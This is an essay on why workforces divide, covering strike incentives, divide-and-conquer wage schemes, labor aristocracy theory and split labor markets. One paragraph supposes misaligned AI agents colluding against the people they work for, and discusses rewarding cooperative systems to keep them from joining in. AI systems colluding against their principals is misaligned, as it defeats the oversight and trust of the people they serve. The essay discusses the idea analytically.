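# Labor aristocracy, split labor markets and company unions: how workforces are divided, and whether AI systems could be

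## Strikes, solidarity and the reasons to treat workers unequally

In a strike, employees jointly refuse to work to try to win better terms from their employer. A strike succeeds by stopping production, so an employer can defeat it by keeping enough people at work. Historians, sociologists and economists have long asked why workers with the same employer so often fail to act together. In several of their explanations, some workers have better pay or safer jobs than others, and this unequal treatment keeps them from uniting.

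In this literature, solidarity means workers' willingness to make sacrifices to act together. A strikebreaker is anyone who works for an employer during a strike against it, whether a new hire or a regular employee who keeps working. A selective concession gives better terms to some workers but not others.

### Why strikes are hard to hold together

The standard account of why strikes are hard to sustain comes from the American economist Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson called higher wages and shorter hours collective goods because once a union wins them, everyone in the group gets them, including people who did nothing to help. But a striker normally gives up a whole income until the employer settles, and in a large plant one person's absence hardly changes the result. A strike also makes labor scarce, so those who keep working may earn more. Olson concluded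 that all the economic incentives on an individual favor crossing the picket line.

Olson argued that even if the members of a large group all wanted the same thing and agreed on how to get it, they would fail to act unless each had some private reason to take part. These "selective incentives" could be social, such as avoiding being shunned by workmates, or material. The Amalgamated Society of Engineers, founded in Britain in 1851, paid its members unemployment and sickness benefits, and American railroad unions offered insurance when many companies would not sell it to railroad workers. But Olson thought that large unions survived mainly by compulsion, through rules that made membership a condition of the job and through picket lines backed by the threat of force.

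Not everyone accepted the emphasis on compulsion. During the Second World War, the U.S. government gave union members an "escape period" in which they could leave, then required them to stay until the next contract. The writer Joseph Rosenfarb pointed out that only a small fraction of 1 percent left. Olson replied that totalitarian governments win elections by similar margins. His reply has some force if workmates could see who left, but the episode is still hard to reconcile with a theory that most people would rather not pay. Naylor (1989) suggested in *Strikes, Free Riders, and Social Customs* how both could be true, since a custom of standing together can keep support for a strike stable despite the temptation to free-ride.

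The strength of that temptation depends on how much each extra striker adds to the chance of winning. Calvete and Griebeler (2025), in *Union strikes as coordination games*, model this with two workers who each want a raise. Striking costs each of them something, and a strike is more likely to win if both join. If it wins, both get the raise, whether or not they both went on strike. Suppose the raise is worth 10 and striking costs 3. Each worker's expected payoff is then 10 times the chance of winning, minus 3 if that worker strikes.

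| Chance of winning with one striker, with two | Both strike | Stay in while the other strikes | Strike alone | Neither strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 70% | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 10%, 80% | 5 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 20%, 40% | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

In the top row, one worker will strike while the other stays in. In the middle row, each will strike only if they expect the other to, so a strike depends on their confidence in each other. In the bottom row, each does better by staying in, whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint strike to none. Calvete and Griebeler treat confidence as the deciding factor whenever a strike is worthwhile if both workers join but not if only one does. This condition is slightly too broad, because the bottom row also meets it. Confidence is enough only if the second striker adds more to the expected gain than they lose by striking.

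In their model of a large workforce, a striker loses *g* whether or not the strike wins. A worker who stays on the job loses *k* if it wins, because the union can then deny that worker its services. A worker is therefore indifferent between striking and working when the chance of victory is *g*/*k*. This condition yields a threshold for a firm's resistance, defined as the share of the workforce that must strike before the firm gives in. The strike beats every firm whose resistance is below (*k* − *g*)/*k*, which is three quarters when *g* is 1 and *k* is 4.

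The size of the raise does not appear in the formula because strikers and strikebreakers both receive it, so even a large raise gives nobody a reason to choose one side. This assumes, as Calvete and Griebeler state, that the firm pays all its workers alike. If the firm instead pays a bonus *b* to everyone who stays at work, whether or not the strike succeeds, the threshold drops to (*k* − *g* − *b*)/*k*. A bonus of 1 lowers the threshold from three quarters to one half, and a bonus of 3 lowers it to zero, so in this model a modest bonus keeps people at work.

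### A plant of one hundred

Suppose a plant employs 100 people and can keep running with 40. The workers strike for a raise of $2 a day, which would cost the employer $200 a day. The employer instead offers 30 of them an extra $3 a day to keep working, which costs $90, and hires 10 replacements at $4 a day above the old wage, which costs $40. The total is $130 a day, $70 less than the raise would have cost, and the strike fails because the plant keeps running. The 30 who stayed earn $1 a day more than they would have if the strike had succeeded, and the other 70 gain nothing.

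The sum leaves out whatever the plant loses by running short-handed, and it depends on four assumptions, any of which can fail.

The employer saves money only if forty people are enough to run the plant. If it needs sixty, another twenty replacements at the same rate add 80, bringing the bill to 210, which is more than the raise would cost.

The employer must also be able to find replacements cheaply enough. The example assumes that no more than thirty regular employees will stay for a wage of 3, since employing all forty at that wage would cost only 120. The employer can pay each of the ten outsiders up to 11 a day before settling becomes cheaper.

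The thirty workers also have reason to doubt the employer's promise. The employer needs them badly during the strike but much less afterwards, when nothing obvious prevents a return to the old wage. A worker who foresees this will discount the promised 3 or ask for something harder to take back, such as a promotion or a written contract.

The last assumption, that the other workers cannot outbid the offer, is the least obvious. Victory is worth 140 a day to the seventy. Each of the thirty gains only 1 a day more from the employer's offer than from a victory, so the seventy could win them all back for a little over 30 a day and keep nearly 110. The employer can raise the offer, but after paying the replacements it can spend only 160 a day on the thirty before granting the strikers' raise becomes cheaper. That is about 5.33 each, or 3.33 more than a victory would bring them, and the seventy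 could match it for 100. The strikers could therefore outbid the employer in principle, but they will have the money only if they win, and they must first collect it from one another, which is Olson's problem again.

The employer may be able to pay less than 3. With exactly forty people at work, any one of them can shut the plant by walking out, so each of the thirty chooses between 3 and 2. If there are forty-one, one person leaving doesn't shut it. A worker who leaves then joins a losing strike and gets nothing, so almost any premium will keep the rest at work, provided that each expects the others to stay.

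An employer can pay to create that expectation, and the cheapest way may be to pay identical workers different amounts. Suppose three workers would each face abuse and lost friendships for crossing a picket line. The harm is equivalent to losing 6 for a worker who crosses alone, 4 for each of two who cross together, and 2 for each if all three cross. If the employer offers each worker slightly more than 2, all three may work, but they may equally well all strike, because nobody wants to cross alone. To be certain that all three will work at equal pay, the employer must offer each slightly more than 6, or about 18 in all. Unequal offers achieve the same result for about 12. One worker is offered slightly more than 6 and will work whatever the others do. The second, knowing this, will work for slightly more than 4, and the third, knowing that both others will work, will accept slightly more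 than 2.

Economists call this a divide-and-conquer scheme. *Unraveling Coordination Problems* (2023) describes the general method, which is to rank the players and offer each a subsidy that is enough to persuade them if everyone ranked earlier goes along and everyone ranked later does not. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of research on incentive design, traces a closely related result to the economist Eyal Winter, who showed that when each person's effort makes the others' more productive, an employer who must guard against the worst outcome does best to reward identical people unequally.

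The result does not always hold. According to the same survey, arbitrarily small bonuses are enough, without any favoritism, if the paymaster can see what everyone does and can make each person's reward depend on the others' actions. *Unraveling Coordination Problems* also differs from Winter, finding that equal rewards are optimal in a setting where everyone knows all the offers. Still, Winter's argument gives a reason to pay workers unequally that requires neither prejudice nor a wish to make them dislike each other.

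Posner, Spier and Vermeule's *Divide and Conquer* (2009) catalogues the ways a third party can stop others from cooperating to its disadvantage, with labor law among its applications. Besides bribes, these include penalties and sabotaging communication. Sabotage suits situations like the middle row of the table above, where workers will strike if they trust each other to strike. The employer need not make any of them better off, because it may be enough to keep them from finding out what the others intend.

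### Who divides, who gains, and for how long

In the example, the employer divides the workers, the employer and the favored workers benefit, and the division may not outlast the strike. The main accounts of divided workforces disagree about who creates the division, who benefits from it and how long it lasts.

According to the theory of the labor aristocracy, privileges win an upper layer of workers over to the employers' side. In split labor market theory, which the sociologist Edna Bonacich proposed in the 1970s, better-paid workers create the division themselves by shutting out rivals who would do the same work for less. A group of mostly radical economists argue that employers foster divisions by race, sex or rank and profit from them. Historians have long disagreed about company unions, which represent employees but are set up or controlled by the employer. Some see them as an instrument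 of control, and others as a limited voice for workers.

Whether the favored workers are making a mistake depends partly on who gains. The thirty in the example are not making one, because they prefer 3 to 2. *Divide and Conquer* (Roemer 1979, not the legal taxonomy of the same name) models a workforce in which friction between white and Black workers weakens their bargaining power. In some of its equilibria, both groups are worse off than they would be without the friction, and only the employers gain. If that is the usual case, an appeal to self-interest might be enough to unite the workers, but if favored workers usually gain, as the thirty do, someone would have to ask them to give something up.

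The accounts also differ on whether a division can last. In *Dual Labor Markets*, Reich, Gordon and Edwards (1973) summarized the orthodox economic prediction that competition will wear down differences between groups of workers over time. They replied that by most measures the differences in the United States were not disappearing. Roemer offered a reason why they might persist, which is that market forces cannot undo the discrimination where bargaining strength sets wages. A premium that an employer pays to break one strike is much less durable.

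### Dividing on purpose

Unequal treatment can divide workers even when no one intends it to. The employer in the example may care only about keeping the plant open and never think about what the thirty and the seventy will say to each other afterwards.

Reich and colleagues built their history of American labor markets around this distinction. They separated deliberate efforts to divide workers, such as hiring rival nationalities into the same plant and spreading rumors among them, from what they called systemic forces. Large firms with expensive machinery needed steady demand, so they passed unstable lines of production to small subcontractors, whose jobs became unstable too. This split the workforce into secure and insecure parts, an effect the three economists described as "unintended, though not undesired". Even the deliberate efforts were only loosely deliberate. Employers responded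 to immediate problems, and others copied whatever worked, without necessarily understanding all the consequences. This is plausible as history, but it makes intent hard to establish from outcomes, since a policy that spread because it happened to divide workers looks much like one designed to divide them.

The German sociologist Georg Simmel drew a similar distinction for groups of three. *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel* explains that the *tertius gaudens*, or rejoicing third, usually just takes advantage of an existing quarrel. The third party who follows *divide et impera*, or divide and rule, plays a more active part. An employer who merely profits from a quarrel will lose the advantage when it fades, but one who set out to divide the workforce has a motive to start another.

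American law has sometimes prohibited unequal treatment even when the employer had a business reason for it. In *National Labor Relations Board v. Erie Resistor Corp* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an employer who had given 20 years of extra seniority to replacements and to strikers who returned to work during the strike. Where layoffs follow seniority, a newcomer with that credit would keep a job that a striker with 15 years' service would lose. The credit cost the employer no money because it came at the expense of the remaining strikers' job security. The employer said it needed the measure to keep operating, but the Court upheld the labor board's ruling that the scheme was unlawful, even without a finding of specific illegal intent.

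People have recently begun to ask these questions about artificial intelligence. AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, do a growing share of paid work. Some writers worry that misaligned systems, whose aims conflict with those of the people they work for, might act together against those people. These writers propose rewarding cooperative systems so that they do not side with the misaligned ones. This would be a selective concession, and its success would depend on much the same things as the offer to the thirty workers, starting with whether the systems had any reason to believe the promise.

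## The claim that privileges win over an upper layer of workers

Marxists developed the theory of the labor aristocracy to explain why most industrial workers in the richest countries had not turned against capitalism, as Marxists had expected. According to the theory, some capitalists earn superprofits, or profits above the normal rate, and part of this money reaches a minority of workers as higher pay, safer jobs or official posts. These workers have something to lose by opposing their employers. Because they also dominate the unions and workers' parties, their caution holds back other workers.

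### From Engels to Lenin

Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, first wrote down part of this idea in his *Letter to Karl Marx, October 7, 1858*, while he was running a cotton business in Manchester. Trade was booming. The Chartists, who had led a mass campaign for working men's votes, had dwindled so far that one of their last leaders, Ernest Jones, was seeking an alliance with middle-class reformers. Engels connected Jones's move with English workers becoming "more and more bourgeois". He thought this partly justified in a nation that exploited the entire world, and hoped that a couple of thoroughly bad years might help. He was writing about the English working class as a whole, not an upper layer.

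In *England in 1845 and in 1885*, Engels argued that Britain's near-monopoly of world manufacturing had brought most workers only temporary gains, which were wiped out by unemployment, new machinery and migration from the countryside. Two "protected" groups had gained permanently. Factory hands had won legal limits on their working day. The engineers, carpenters, bricklayers and other members of the great trade unions had become comfortable and had been on excellent terms with their employers for more than fifteen years. Engels called these union members "an aristocracy among the working class". He thought manufacturers had come to tolerate unions and factory laws they had once fought because they had learned that they could not hold full political power without working-class help.

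Engels's account contains two explanations. He said that English workers had shared in the benefits of the country's industrial monopoly, and that the privileged minority had pocketed most of that share. But he also said that these particular trades did well because neither women and children nor machines could yet compete with the men in them. Craftsmen could have that advantage even in a country without an industrial monopoly.

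The Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin also attacked this layer of workers. His *On the International Workingmen's Association and Karl Marx*, written in 1872, the year Marx's supporters expelled him from the International, accused the Marxists of treating the best-paid and most cultured workers as the flower of their class. He considered these workers "semi-bourgeois", feared that they would become a new governing class, and put his own hopes in the poorest and least educated. (The translator added the phrase "aristocracy of labor" to the English version; the French has no equivalent.) Bakunin did not explain where the better-paid workers' money came from or claim that anyone bribed them. He thought a comfortable life was enough to spread middle-class prejudices among them.

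The theory took its best-known form during the First World War. Europe's socialist parties had pledged to resist a war, but in 1914 most of their leaders supported their own governments. In *Imperialism and the Split in Socialism*, Lenin (1916) blamed this on the superprofits that Britain, France, Germany and the United States drew from colonies, cartels and giant banks. He estimated that one such power made about a billion francs a year in superprofits, and that its capitalists could spend about 100 million of that bribing the upper layer of their workers.

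How the money was divided matters more than Lenin allowed. He treated it as a secondary question, and his list of recipients runs from labor ministers and union officials to members of narrow craft unions and office employees. At the prewar exchange rate of about 25 francs to the pound, a hundred million francs was £4 million. Divided among a million skilled workers, that comes to £4 a year each. In Britain in 1906, a man on a good wage of 40 shillings a week earned about £39 a year more than a man on 25 shillings, so the bribe would account for only a tenth of the gap. Divided among ten thousand officials, editors and politicians, the same sum comes to £400 each, nearly four years' wages for the man on 40 shillings. It could have bought leaders much more easily than a whole layer of the workforce.

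Much of his own evidence concerns leaders. He wrote that the ruling class used soft jobs in government, on wartime committees, at respectable newspapers and in law-abiding unions to attract and reward moderate labor representatives. He added that nobody could govern in an age of elections without a mass following, so politicians such as the British minister David Lloyd George also won social reforms, including insurance, for "docile workers".

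Yuly Martov, a leader of the rival Menshevik wing of Russian socialism, objected that the revolutionary cause would be hopeless if the most skilled workers "fatally drifted away from it". Lenin replied that certain groups had already drifted, which set aside whether the drift was inevitable but did not answer Martov's worry. His better answer was that the bribery could not last. He argued that England had corrupted its workers for decades because no other country had a comparable monopoly. Now that several powers were fighting over the spoils, each could bribe only a smaller group for a shorter time. However, the reformist parties he had in mind outlived him, and several governed for long periods after 1945.

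### Who belonged to the upper layer

Lenin took his model from nineteenth-century Britain, and the British Marxist historian Eric Hobsbawm later tried to establish who the privileged workers there had been. Hobsbawm (1954), in *The Labour Aristocracy in 19th Century Britain*, a chapter of the collection *Democracy and the Labour Movement*, listed six criteria for membership:

- the level and regularity of a worker's earnings
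- his prospects of social security
- his conditions of work, including how foremen and masters treated him
- his relations with the social strata above and below him
- his general conditions of living
- his own prospects of advancement and those of his children

He relied mainly on earnings, which he thought were by far the most important criterion and the only one with even roughly complete records. The regularity of earnings mattered as well as their level. Almost two-thirds of gas stokers earned 35 shillings a week in 1906, but their work was irregular and people did not normally regard them as labor aristocrats.

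On this basis Hobsbawm put the stratum at between 10 and 20 percent of the working class, with large differences between industries. In 1906, 32 percent of male printing workers and 27 percent of those in iron and steel earned 40 shillings or more, compared with 5 percent in linen and 2 percent in jute. At the top, the stratum merged into clerks, shopkeepers and small masters, which Hobsbawm thought helped to explain why it voted Liberal and long failed to form its own party. It was much more sharply divided from the laborers below it. A writer in 1873 said craftsmen believed that laborers were an inferior class who should be "kept in their place".

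Unions' politics seemed closely tied to their members' pay. Nearly all the best-paid trades of 1906 had unions with what Hobsbawm called an unbrokenly conservative record. Cotton spinners invested their own and their union's savings in the mills, and the boilermakers' officials later became officials of employers' associations. Most of the older craft unions that joined the Labour Party's forerunner early were in trouble. Compositors faced new typesetting machines, ironfounders faced machine molding, and bookbinders were fighting mechanization. The highly paid steel smelters also joined early, and Hobsbawm suggested this was because their trade recruited many promoted laborers.

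The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from a few dozen trades, and he explained the exceptions one at a time. It also points to the security of workers' positions rather than their level of pay. Compositors were still well paid when they turned to the new party, but their position had become less secure.

### Three places the surplus could come from

In Hobsbawm's explanation of high craft wages, the surplus comes from control of a skill and does not require an empire. Unemployed people can compete for unskilled jobs more easily than for skilled ones, so they hold down laborers' wages most. British craftsmen could also "make their labour artificially scarce", for example by restricting entry to their trade. This practice became central to split labor market theory.

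A third version appeared in the United States in the early 1980s. *Exploring Working-Class Consciousness* (2010), a long critique of the whole theory by the American sociologist Charles Post, traces it to Max Elbaum and Robert Seltzer. They recognized that overseas profits were too small to explain pay differences at home and looked instead to corporations in industries such as steel and automobiles. The enormous cost of entering these industries kept competitors out, so the corporations could charge higher prices. Their unions negotiated a share of the resulting superprofits.

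| Source of the surplus | Who shares in it | How it reaches them | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empire and foreign investment | Skilled workers and labor officials in rich countries | Wages, secure jobs, official posts, social reforms | Loss of the empire, or rivalry between empires |
| Monopoly at home | Union members in large corporations | Union contracts | New competitors |
| Control of a skill | Craftsmen who can limit entry to their trade | Scarcity of their labor | Machines or training that make the skill common |

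Each version implies a time when the privileges should fade, and Engels's original argument fits the history badly. He expected craftsmen to sink toward the level of other workers once Britain lost its industrial monopoly. But Post notes that American and German producers were successfully challenging British manufacturers after 1870, when the labor aristocracy's supposed influence was at its height. In *Lenin and the “Aristocracy of Labor”* (Monthly Review, 1970), Hobsbawm wrote that the stratum probably peaked in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Lenin argued that Britain had lost its industrial monopoly but kept its colonies.

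The 1970 essay raises a different problem for Lenin. If workers and capitalists in one country share the proceeds of exploiting others, why should only a minority of workers benefit? In mid-Victorian Britain, workers could get a share only through the market, which favored those with bargaining power. By 1914, cartels and price agreements could spread concessions to all the workers in an industry, and insurance probably did more for the poor than for workers who were already comfortable. Hobsbawm suggested in Monthly Review that Lenin insisted on a small minority largely for political reasons, because he wanted to split the socialist movement and needed an uncorrupted mass to appeal to.

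The skill version also has weaknesses. Post cites the historian Marc Linder's finding that by 1900 fewer than one percent of British unions maintained apprenticeship programs. If so, formal apprenticeship can hardly explain the high craft wages of 1906. However, the figure counts unions, not members, and a trade can limit entry in other ways. Post also argues that craft unions could not secure year-round work for all their members, and that families moved in and out of skilled work too often to form a lasting upper layer.

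Post and Hobsbawm also disagree about whether the privileges were growing. Hobsbawm says the gap between skilled and unskilled pay widened between the 1840s and 1890, while Post, again following Linder, says wage differences shrank in the 1870s and 1880s. Both could be right, because they measure different things. Linder's evidence includes the movement of workers out of the worst-paid trades and a fall in the number of women and children in less skilled jobs. Such changes narrow wage differences across the whole economy even if the pay gap between craftsmen and the laborers working beside them widens.

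### The skilled man and his helpers

Some skilled workers were also small employers. A firm would pay the skilled man a set price for a finished job, and he would hire helpers and pay them by the day. Suppose a job brings in 80 shillings and needs two helpers at 4 shillings a day each. If it takes six days, the helpers cost 48 shillings and the skilled man keeps 32, a little over 5 a day. If he drives them to finish in five days, he keeps 40, or 8 a day, while each helper loses a day's pay for the same work.

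Hobsbawm called the resulting problem "co-exploitation", and thought that subcontracting, together with very high nominal wages, had made iron and steel a stronghold of the labor aristocracy. Subcontracting should divide workers more sharply than high pay alone, because the subcontractor has to pay for any raise his laborers win. A craftsman whose employer pays the laborers directly may look down on them, but he need not lose anything if they win a raise.

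The historian John Foster extended this argument in the 1970s. He held that after 1850 skilled engineers, cotton spinners and some miners set the pace for less skilled workers on management's behalf, which tied the skilled workers to their employers' interests. Post answers that skilled men had already supervised others in mining, iron, textiles and construction before 1830, so the practice cannot explain a conservative turn after 1850. The miners in Foster's account supervised nobody. They were checkweighmen, union members who determined independently of management how much coal the miners had produced. In cotton mills, employers often hired entire households and put the men in charge of their own wives and children. After 1850, managers in metalworking and cotton tried to take back supervision.

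These objections mainly weaken Foster's dates. Post accepts that engineering workers acted as pace-setting supervisors before the 1880s, and the conflict of interest in those workshops was real whenever it began. But that conflict could not have turned the many well-paid craftsmen who hired no one into conservatives.

### Could foreign profits pay for it?

To test the empire version, Post compared the profits that U.S. companies earned abroad with the total pay of workers in the United States.

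| Year | Foreign profits as a share of all U.S. profits | Foreign profits as a percentage of U.S. wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 5.7% | 1.9% |
| 1966 | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| 1979 | 22.6% | 4.2% |
| 1990 | 22.4% | 3.7% |
| 2003 | 29.7% | 6.0% |

The accounts do not separate profits made in poor countries from those made in rich ones. Post assumed that half came from Africa, Asia and Latin America, which had about a quarter of U.S. foreign investment. This assumption favors the theory, because it requires investments there to have earned three times the rate of return of those elsewhere, and Post thought more than double was unlikely. On this assumption, profits from poor countries equaled 1 to 2 percent of U.S. wages for most of the period before 1995, and 2 to 3 percent in the 1990s. Post contrasted these figures with pay gaps inside the United States, such as the 64 percent gap between janitors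 in restaurants and bars and automobile workers.

Post divided the profits among all workers, but the theory concerns a minority. Suppose profits from poor countries equal 3 percent of all wages, and the favored workers earn a fifth of all wages. If companies gave these workers all of those profits, the money would make up 15 percent of their pay, which is still far less than the gap. If companies gave them only a tenth, the proportion in Lenin's arithmetic, it would make up 1.5 percent. Post's conclusion still holds, but by a smaller margin than his percentages suggest.

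The Victorian figures are less clear-cut. Linder assumed that British capitalists gave labor aristocrats a quarter of their profits from foreign investment in 1867. Each labor aristocrat in England and Wales would then have received a little over £8, about an eighth of his annual income. Post presents this as too small to matter. Yet it would account for nearly half of the pay difference between a laborer and a craftsman who earned 40 percent more, and a quarter of the difference if the craftsman earned twice as much. The assumed quarter is the weak point, and with Lenin's figure of a tenth, the payment falls to a little over £3.

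The version that relies on monopoly at home fails for a different reason. Post reports that the economist Willi Semmler found a link between concentrated industries and high profits in the United States and West Germany before 1970, but that the link nearly disappeared in the 1970s and early 1980s. Steel and automobile companies began to demand wage cuts and to hire new workers on lower pay scales. Post concludes that capital-intensive firms can pay more because their unit costs are lower, and that workers get the money only if they have effective unions. This changes the explanation of where the surplus comes from but keeps much of the rest of the claim, since Post still holds that some workers earn more because they work for firms that can afford it.

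### Cheap imports and the meaning of privilege

Foreign profits may be the wrong measure of what rich countries gain from poor ones. The economist Arghiri Emmanuel argued in the 1970s that poor countries also lose through trade, because low wages lead them to sell their goods for less than the labor in them is worth. Zak Cope, a defender of the labor aristocracy theory, centered *Global Wage Scaling and Left Ideology*, his 2013 reply to Post, on this kind of hidden transfer.

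Suppose a worker takes two hours to sew a shirt in a country where the wage is $1 an hour, and the factory sells it for $3. The accounts record a profit of $1. At a wage of $15 an hour, the same two hours would cost $30. If an hour of work is worth the same everywhere, the importing country has received $27 of labor without paying for it, and none of that $27 appears as foreign profit.

Post explains wage differences mainly by productivity. If a better-equipped worker in the rich country could sew the shirt in the example in ten minutes, the labor would cost $2.50 there, less than the price of the imported shirt, and there would be no hidden transfer. How long the shirt takes in each country can be measured, but whether to compare the countries by hours worked or by shirts produced depends on what "value" means, which better trade statistics will not settle.

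Post had already argued that cheap imports, if they are a privilege, are one that all workers in rich countries share, since low-paid janitors buy cheap shirts too. He quotes the Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel's conclusion that the real labor aristocracy is the whole working class of the rich countries. Post himself thinks these workers lose more from competition with low-wage workers abroad than they gain from cheap imports. Cope counts most workers in rich countries as privileged, so he and Post disagree about definitions as well as figures.

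The wider definition does little to explain why people with the same employer fail to act together. It may help explain why workers in Detroit and Dhaka do not support each other, but it cannot explain a division inside a Detroit factory, because everyone there belongs to the labor aristocracy under that definition.

### Well-paid radicals

Post collects cases in which the best-paid workers were among the most radical, many involving skilled metalworkers between 1914 and 1920. If privilege makes workers moderate, the best-paid should be the least radical.

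Most Bolshevik party members were skilled metalworkers in the largest factories of cities such as Petrograd, and they were the best-paid industrial workers in Russia. Lower-paid textile workers, most of them women, generally supported the Mensheviks or stayed out of politics until the revolution began. The German Communist Party became a mass movement in 1920, when tens of thousands of well-paid metalworkers joined from the Independent Socialists. In Berlin, a network of shop stewards made up largely of skilled metalworkers had already led a large strike against the war in January 1918. The French and Italian Communist parties grew by recruiting machinists who had led the postwar strikes, and in Turin metalworkers occupied their factories in September 1920. On the River Clyde in Scotland, skilled engineers struck during the war in defiance of their union leaders.

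Lenin led the Bolsheviks and knew who their members were. As Post points out, he had written in 1899 that better-off workers took up socialist ideas faster and more easily than others.

Post gives several reasons for the pattern. These workers were concentrated in large plants that were central to the economy, where a strike did great damage. They tended to defend the jobs they had, while the low-paid more often looked for better jobs elsewhere. Employers also targeted them first when cutting costs. In the years before 1914, new lathes, drilling and grinding machines, along with time-and-motion studies, had narrowed the gap between skilled metalworkers and other workers.

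A defender of the theory can reply that if these men rebelled because they were losing their privileges, secure privileges may have kept others quiet. This fits the trades Hobsbawm found joining the new Labour Party as machines arrived. It also fits the Clyde, where the engineers' grievances included the government's use of less skilled labor on work they regarded as their own. But workers with secure jobs have also led radical movements. Post's examples include the metalworkers of São Paulo, among the best-paid and most secure workers in Brazil, whose strikes in the 1970s led to a new union federation and eventually to the Workers' Party.

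The cases show that high pay does not reliably produce moderation, but Post does not say how many well-paid workers stayed moderate, so the cases cannot show that high pay produces radicalism. Grigory Zinoviev, Lenin's ally, held that skilled, well-paid workers also made up most of the reformist German Social Democratic Party before 1914. If skilled workers were simply the most likely to join any party, they would be common among both reformists and revolutionaries. A proper test of the theory would compare the two parties' members with workers who joined neither.

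### Loyal to the employer, or only moderate?

The theory has much stronger evidence that privileged workers vote for moderate parties than that they are loyal to their employers. A worker can vote for a moderate party and still strike hard against his own employer. Engels complained that craftsmen were very nice people for a sensible capitalist to deal with, but he also reported that the bricklayers were strong enough to keep machinery out of their trade. Post cites skilled British workers of the 1850s and 1860s who determinedly resisted their employers and sometimes joined the unskilled in wider struggles.

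The nearest thing to loyalty was a shared interest in profits. Spinners who owned shares in the mills had this interest, as did the unions in the "Birmingham Alliances" of the 1890s, which joined with employers in various metal trades to keep prices up. These workers had reason to want their own trade to prosper at the expense of customers and other workers, though they could still quarrel with employers over how to divide the gains.

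More often the craft unions were indifferent to other workers. Hobsbawm argued in Monthly Review that Lenin had explained this better before the war than he did during it. In *What Is to Be Done?* (1902), Lenin observed that conditions differ from trade to trade, so unions that fight only over pay and conditions will fight separately. Each group then pursues its own interest, if necessary in alliance with its employer. This explanation doesn't depend on superprofits or a bribe, and it applies to poorly paid trades as much as well-paid ones.

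Workers can defeat a strike without liking their employer or sharing its politics. The thirty workers in the earlier example kept the plant running because they preferred an extra $3 a day to $2.

### Did anyone intend a bribe?

A bribe is a payment that someone makes in return for particular conduct and would not otherwise make. Skilled workers' wages mostly don't fit this definition. If craftsmen earned more because they had made themselves scarce, employers were paying what they had to. Hobsbawm thought employers could often hire even labor aristocrats for much less than the market would bear, because craftsmen asked for what custom regarded as a fair wage and were slow to learn to charge more.

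Lenin's version also faces the collective action problem that Olson described among workers. If high pay for skilled men does make a country's politics safer for capitalists, every capitalist in the country benefits, but the firm that pays it bears the whole cost. Each firm would do better to leave the bribing to the others. Lenin avoided this problem by treating "the bourgeoisie" as a single actor with shared funds.

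Governments and employers' associations come closer to being such an actor, and Lenin's most convincing examples involve them. They could give a committee seat to a moderate rather than a radical, and later take it away. In 1915, Russian industrialists set up War Industries Committees to support the war effort and added "Workers' Groups" to them. According to a note in Lenin's essay, they did so to bring workers under their influence and win them over to the defense of the country. The Bolsheviks called for a boycott, and by the same account most workers supported it.

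## The claim that better-paid workers shut out cheaper rivals

Craftsmen who limited entry to their trade could raise their pay without a bribe from anyone. Split labor market theory begins with workers like these. Edna Bonacich proposed the theory in 1972 to explain hostility between ethnic groups, which she traced to competition over jobs. In her account, employers are eager to hire cheaper workers, and better-paid workers try to prevent it.

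### What makes one worker cheaper than another

In *A Theory of Ethnic Antagonism*, Bonacich defined a split labor market as one with a large difference in the price of labor for the same occupation. That price includes the wage and everything else a worker costs the employer, including recruitment, transport, any housing, schooling or health care the employer must provide, and the cost of labor unrest. Whitney's 1985 thesis, *The Dialectics of Exploitation and Discrimination in the Labour Market*, quotes her definition.

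Two workers on the same wage can therefore have different prices. Suppose a company pays local workers and recruits from abroad $3 a day each. Strikes by the local workers cost it an average of 60 cents per local worker per day. The recruits never strike, but transporting and housing them costs 20 cents a day each. A recruit is then 40 cents a day cheaper than a local worker. Whitney calls the concept a catch-all, which is partly fair because few employers record what they expect unrest to cost them. A historian who finds that two groups earned equal pay can't rule out a split market.

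Bonacich attributed differences in the price of labor to workers' resources and motives. Poor people accept wages that others would refuse, and people recruited far from home may sign a contract without knowing the going rate. Those without votes, a union or a friendly government have nobody to turn to if the employer breaks the contract. Motives matter because many migrants plan to save a certain sum and go home. They may put up with long hours and bad housing for a few years, and they have little reason to strike for a raise that would come after they leave.

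Such differences in the price of labor often follow ethnic lines, but Bonacich denied that employers set the price by workers' race, and in *Race and Class* called race and ethnicity "in themselves of minimal importance" (Bonacich 1977). A price difference between men and women, or between citizens and foreigners, could split a market in the same way.

### Three interests and two barriers

In the earlier example of a plant with 100 workers, the replacements cost more than the regular employees, so hiring them made sense only during a strike. In a split market the newcomers cost less, so an employer has reason to hire them at any time. The better-paid workers want to keep their jobs and wages. The cheaper workers want access to the better jobs, but the weaknesses that let employers pay them less also make it hard for them to demand that access.

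If the better-paid workers are strong enough, they can end the undercutting through exclusion, which keeps the cheaper group out of the labor market, or through what Bonacich called a caste system, which confines that group to separate and usually worse jobs. She regarded both as victories for higher-paid labor. Exclusion is easiest when the cheaper workers are still abroad and the government can stop them at the border, while a caste system is more practical when they already live in the country and employers depend on them.

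This separates Bonacich from writers who think employers stir up racial conflict to weaken their workers. According to *Split labor market theory* (Brown, 2025), employers in her theory may benefit from the conflict but do not actively cultivate it. The two views also differ on pay. In Bonacich's theory, a successful barrier should raise white workers' wages, whereas the economist Michael Reich predicted that racial division would lower them.

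A barrier against cheaper workers, like a raise, is a collective good in Olson's sense, but some ways of winning one require much less sacrifice from each worker than others. A worker who walks out over the hiring of a newcomer loses a day's pay, but gives up almost nothing by voting for an immigration ban, which the government then pays to enforce once it is law. That may be why both classic cases ended in legislation.

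### Chinese exclusion in California

Chinese migrants in nineteenth-century California had most of the characteristics that Bonacich associated with low-priced labor. Many had borrowed to pay for their passage, many meant to return home, and American law did not let them become citizens or vote. Around 1870 they made up perhaps a quarter of the state's wage workers, but a much smaller share of its population.

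Some wealthy households were eager to hire Chinese workers. Urban's *Race and Demand* describes white elites who praised male Chinese servants as a superior class of domestic labor. Opponents called Chinese workers "coolies", meaning laborers who did not control the terms of their contracts, and said they would bring a new form of slavery into the country.

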